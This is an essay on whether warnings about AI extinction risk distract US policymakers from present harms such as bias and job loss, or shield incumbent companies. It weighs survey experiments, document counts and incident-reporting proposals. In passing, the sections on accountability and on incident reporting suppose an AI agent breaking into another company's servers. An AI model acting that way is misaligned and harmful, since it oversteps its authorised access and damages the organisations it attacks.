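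The argument returned in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower development. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that such warnings advertise the product, since a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity must also be worth enormous investment. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings. A few days of losses don't refute the theory, but they are a difficulty for it because good advertising usually has the opposite effect.

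Lennard's own argument is more persuasive because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. She sets aside what the executives believe and looks at who benefits. Executives began discussing a future danger when schools were banning AI from classrooms and Americans of different political views had begun to oppose data centres. The time journalists and lawmakers spent on that danger left them less time for what the companies were already doing.

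The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* borrows the writer Dan Davies's phrase "accountability sink" for an arrangement that lets people pass on blame until nobody is held responsible. If an AI agent breaks into a company, calling it a "rogue agent" sounds like an explanation but can hide the fact that people chose to build the agent, gave it a task and connected it to a network.

In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball objects that journalists assume the people who build AI know best what it will do. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that news coverage treats industry voices as experts, whether they are hopeful or frightened, and mostly ignores their critics. If a government also relies on the same few companies to learn which harms matter, it could overlook the same harms they do.

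Together, these arguments make a serious charge. Attention is limited, and the people issuing the warnings have an interest in where it goes and describe harm in a way that makes AI's makers seem less responsible.

However, the part about responsibility fits recent bills in Congress poorly. Members who fear loss of control have mostly proposed duties for developers, such as the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules, and liability for hacking by developers' AI agents. *The Other AIs* also concedes that the alarm has led more lawmakers, including in states and cities, to talk seriously about regulation.

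Some critics take a middle position. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper from the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, accepts that powerful AI may bring serious long-term risks. It objects to basing policy on abstractions such as superintelligence and favors rules that hold people accountable for the systems they develop and use.

### The charge that alarm protects incumbents

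Trump's officials have also called the alarm a distraction, for almost the opposite reason. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," said David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, as quoted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the idea that AI would soon match general human intelligence had been harmful. Lennard wants the government to do more about data centres, surveillance and other present harms, while the people around Sacks worried that regulation would stifle the industry. Both sides would be pleased if officials stopped worrying about extinction, but that wouldn't settle whether officials would use the time saved to address present harms.

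Cruz made the economic version of this argument in his letter. He wrote that the 2023 order would discourage innovation and "protect powerful and established AI companies". As in other industries, a rule that costs every company the same amount hurts a small one more, so a large company may welcome a rule that keeps new rivals out.

The order's reporting duty gave incumbents very little protection of this kind. The Commerce Department expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This was a small expense for any company that could afford to train a model above the threshold, and start-ups that trained smaller models did not have to report.

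A licensing system could hurt new companies, which might run out of money while they waited for permission. The charge is therefore stronger against the licence that four senators proposed in 2024 than against the order Cruz was criticising. It also partly applies to the executives' call for a slowdown, since a pause for everyone would keep the leading companies ahead. The critics in The Contrarian suspect that a slowdown might also give companies more time to make money before they go public.

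But the incumbents don't all want the same things. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes that many people in the network support limits on selling advanced chips to China, whereas Altman has been less convinced that American companies are short of chips. Anthropic urged Trump to keep the limits. The suspension of Anthropic's two best models in June 2026 may have helped its competitors, but it did little to protect the industry's leaders as a group.

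### Testing distraction on the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a preferred result.

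Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, and others read about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried people were about different dangers. If talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias, those who had read the catastrophic headlines should have been less worried about such harms than the other participants were.

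The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. The sample was large enough that a substantial drop in concern about immediate harms would probably have shown up.

Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". That leaves open whether it might happen under other conditions. Reading a few headlines in a survey is quite unlike living through three years of news coverage in which one subject repeatedly displaces another on the front page. The researchers also chose what participants saw, whereas an editor who runs an article on extinction may leave out one on a biased hiring tool, so readers may never learn about the tool.

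Other evidence suggests that people can worry about several harms at once. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews earlier polls and finds that Americans express concern about both job loss and existential threats.

Campaigners have struggled to interest people in extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about it have failed to produce lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect human extinction with their own lives. Concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers work partly for campaign groups, which gives them an interest in finding messages that work, but also makes it a little surprising that they found the most dramatic message disappointing.

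Their advice would give people who fear an AI catastrophe a reason to talk more about lost jobs. A campaign that followed it would draw attention to job loss rather than away from it, although it might also use workers' fears to win support for rules that don't help them.

### Agency time and document counts

None of this shows that government agencies can give every concern enough attention. Voters can worry about both bias and bioweapons without neglecting either, but an agency has a fixed number of staff, and the time they spend testing whether a model can help with nerve agents is unavailable for work on hiring software.

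Crowding out is therefore most plausible inside a single small office. The best example is the testing centre at NIST, which has $10 million a year and soon set discrimination aside to focus on weapons and hacking. But the money might not otherwise have gone to testing for bias, because Congress and the White House might have spent less on the centre.

Counting government documents is one way to look beyond a single office. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by Georgetown's CSET, covers most federal AI laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020, and most executive orders from that period. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have classified more than 1,000 of its documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports that they scored each document from 1 to 3 for how thoroughly it covered each of 24 types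 of risk. A passing mention scores 1, and good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description.

This is useful for finding risks that nobody has written about, but much less useful for comparing the government's efforts on catastrophe, bias and jobs. AGORA usually leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as those on fair housing and unemployment insurance, so the government's work on bias and jobs looks smaller than it is. The omission hardly affects how its work on catastrophe looks, because few general laws covered that risk.

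The scores also measure how much a document discusses a risk, not what the document does about that risk. A bill that never left committee can score as highly as a statute, and a memorandum that weakens protection against discrimination may score highly because it discusses the subject at length. Even a steep rise in documents on catastrophe would not show crowding out unless work on the other concerns fell, or grew more slowly than it would have otherwise.

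The strongest federal rules on AI bias came in March 2024, in OMB's memorandum on agencies' own AI. That timing suggests the alarm of 2023 did not distract the executive branch from bias. Congress had been waiting for such guidance since 2020, and OMB finally wrote it because the 2023 executive order required it to. The same order created the category for dangerous models.

Work on bias and work on catastrophic risk may both have benefited from a president who wanted to regulate AI, so it is impossible to say how much more his officials would have done about bias if nobody had worried about extinction. Still, the two efforts grew together, whereas under simple crowding out one would have shrunk as the other grew.

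### Whether catastrophe caused the retreat on bias

The retreat on bias in 2025 had separate causes. Trump objected to diversity and equity policies across the government, and his order against disparate impact applied to decisions by people as well as by software. He would almost certainly have issued it even if nobody had worried about AI causing extinction.

The early months of his administration also cast doubt on the claim that concern about catastrophic risk distracts from other harms. Officials played down AI safety at first, so if catastrophe had been taking attention from bias, attention to bias should have risen, but it fell too. A change of government affects many things at once, so this period can't isolate the effect of playing down safety, but it does show that ignoring one danger doesn't guarantee attention to another.

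There is better evidence of influence in the other direction, with work on catastrophe looking worse to its opponents because it was combined with work on bias. In his 2024 letter, Cruz called NIST's guidelines "woke AI ‘safety’ standards" and treated the order's section on dangerous models as part of a plan to censor speech. He quoted Vice President Harris, who had defined the risks of AI to include threats to "our most vulnerable populations" as well as to humanity as a whole.

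This may help explain why officials who wanted to keep testing models after 2025 described the work as national security and said nothing about fairness. The separation probably protected work on catastrophic risk from the campaign against equity policies. Work on bias may also have lost some allies, since people who cared mainly about bioweapons no longer had to defend it to get what they wanted. Those allies might not have helped much against a determined president.

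### Remedies that serve more than one concern

Some specialists think the government only partly has to choose between these concerns, because it could use many of the same tools for all of them. The Federation of American Scientists briefing recommends more technical staff, better testing and incident reporting, which it says would be worthwhile whichever forecast of AI proves right. It also criticises the way governments divide up the work, because many institutions deal with one sector or policy area while AI's risks cross those boundaries.

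Incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks overlaps with reporting for other AI harms. Suppose one company's AI agent breaks into another company's servers, and a state's fraud detection software wrongly cuts off benefits to thousands of families. In both cases, someone inside the organization has to notice the problem, know which office to tell, and be able to report it without losing their job. Investigators then need the system's records and enough expertise to read them. An office built to handle the first case would have much of what it needed for the second.

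But it would need different rules about who has to report and what counts as a serious incident, because the fraud software might be too small, and each family's loss too modest, to meet the FRONTIER Act's thresholds.

Testing has a similar limit. Government testers need access to a system and skill in designing a fair trial whether they are looking for bias or for help with weapons, but the questions they ask have almost nothing in common. The federation's authors want testers to examine systems as people actually use them, with the surrounding staff and procedures, which would be particularly valuable for detecting bias. A model may rank job applicants fairly in a laboratory and still do harm in an office where a hurried manager never looks past the first five names.

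Shared testing would help least with job loss, since a system that passes every test can put people out of work for that very reason. Frazier suggests sharing the monitoring instead. The experts and tools that track AI's effects on employment could also help spot other dangers early, for instance by showing how quickly companies hand over important work to AI. He thinks help for displaced workers might attract support from both parties, which would make it a practical place to start.

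Secrecy is the main obstacle to going further. A civil rights lawyer, an economist, or a company deciding whether to buy a model could use a published report on how it fails, but none of them can use the classified hacking tests.
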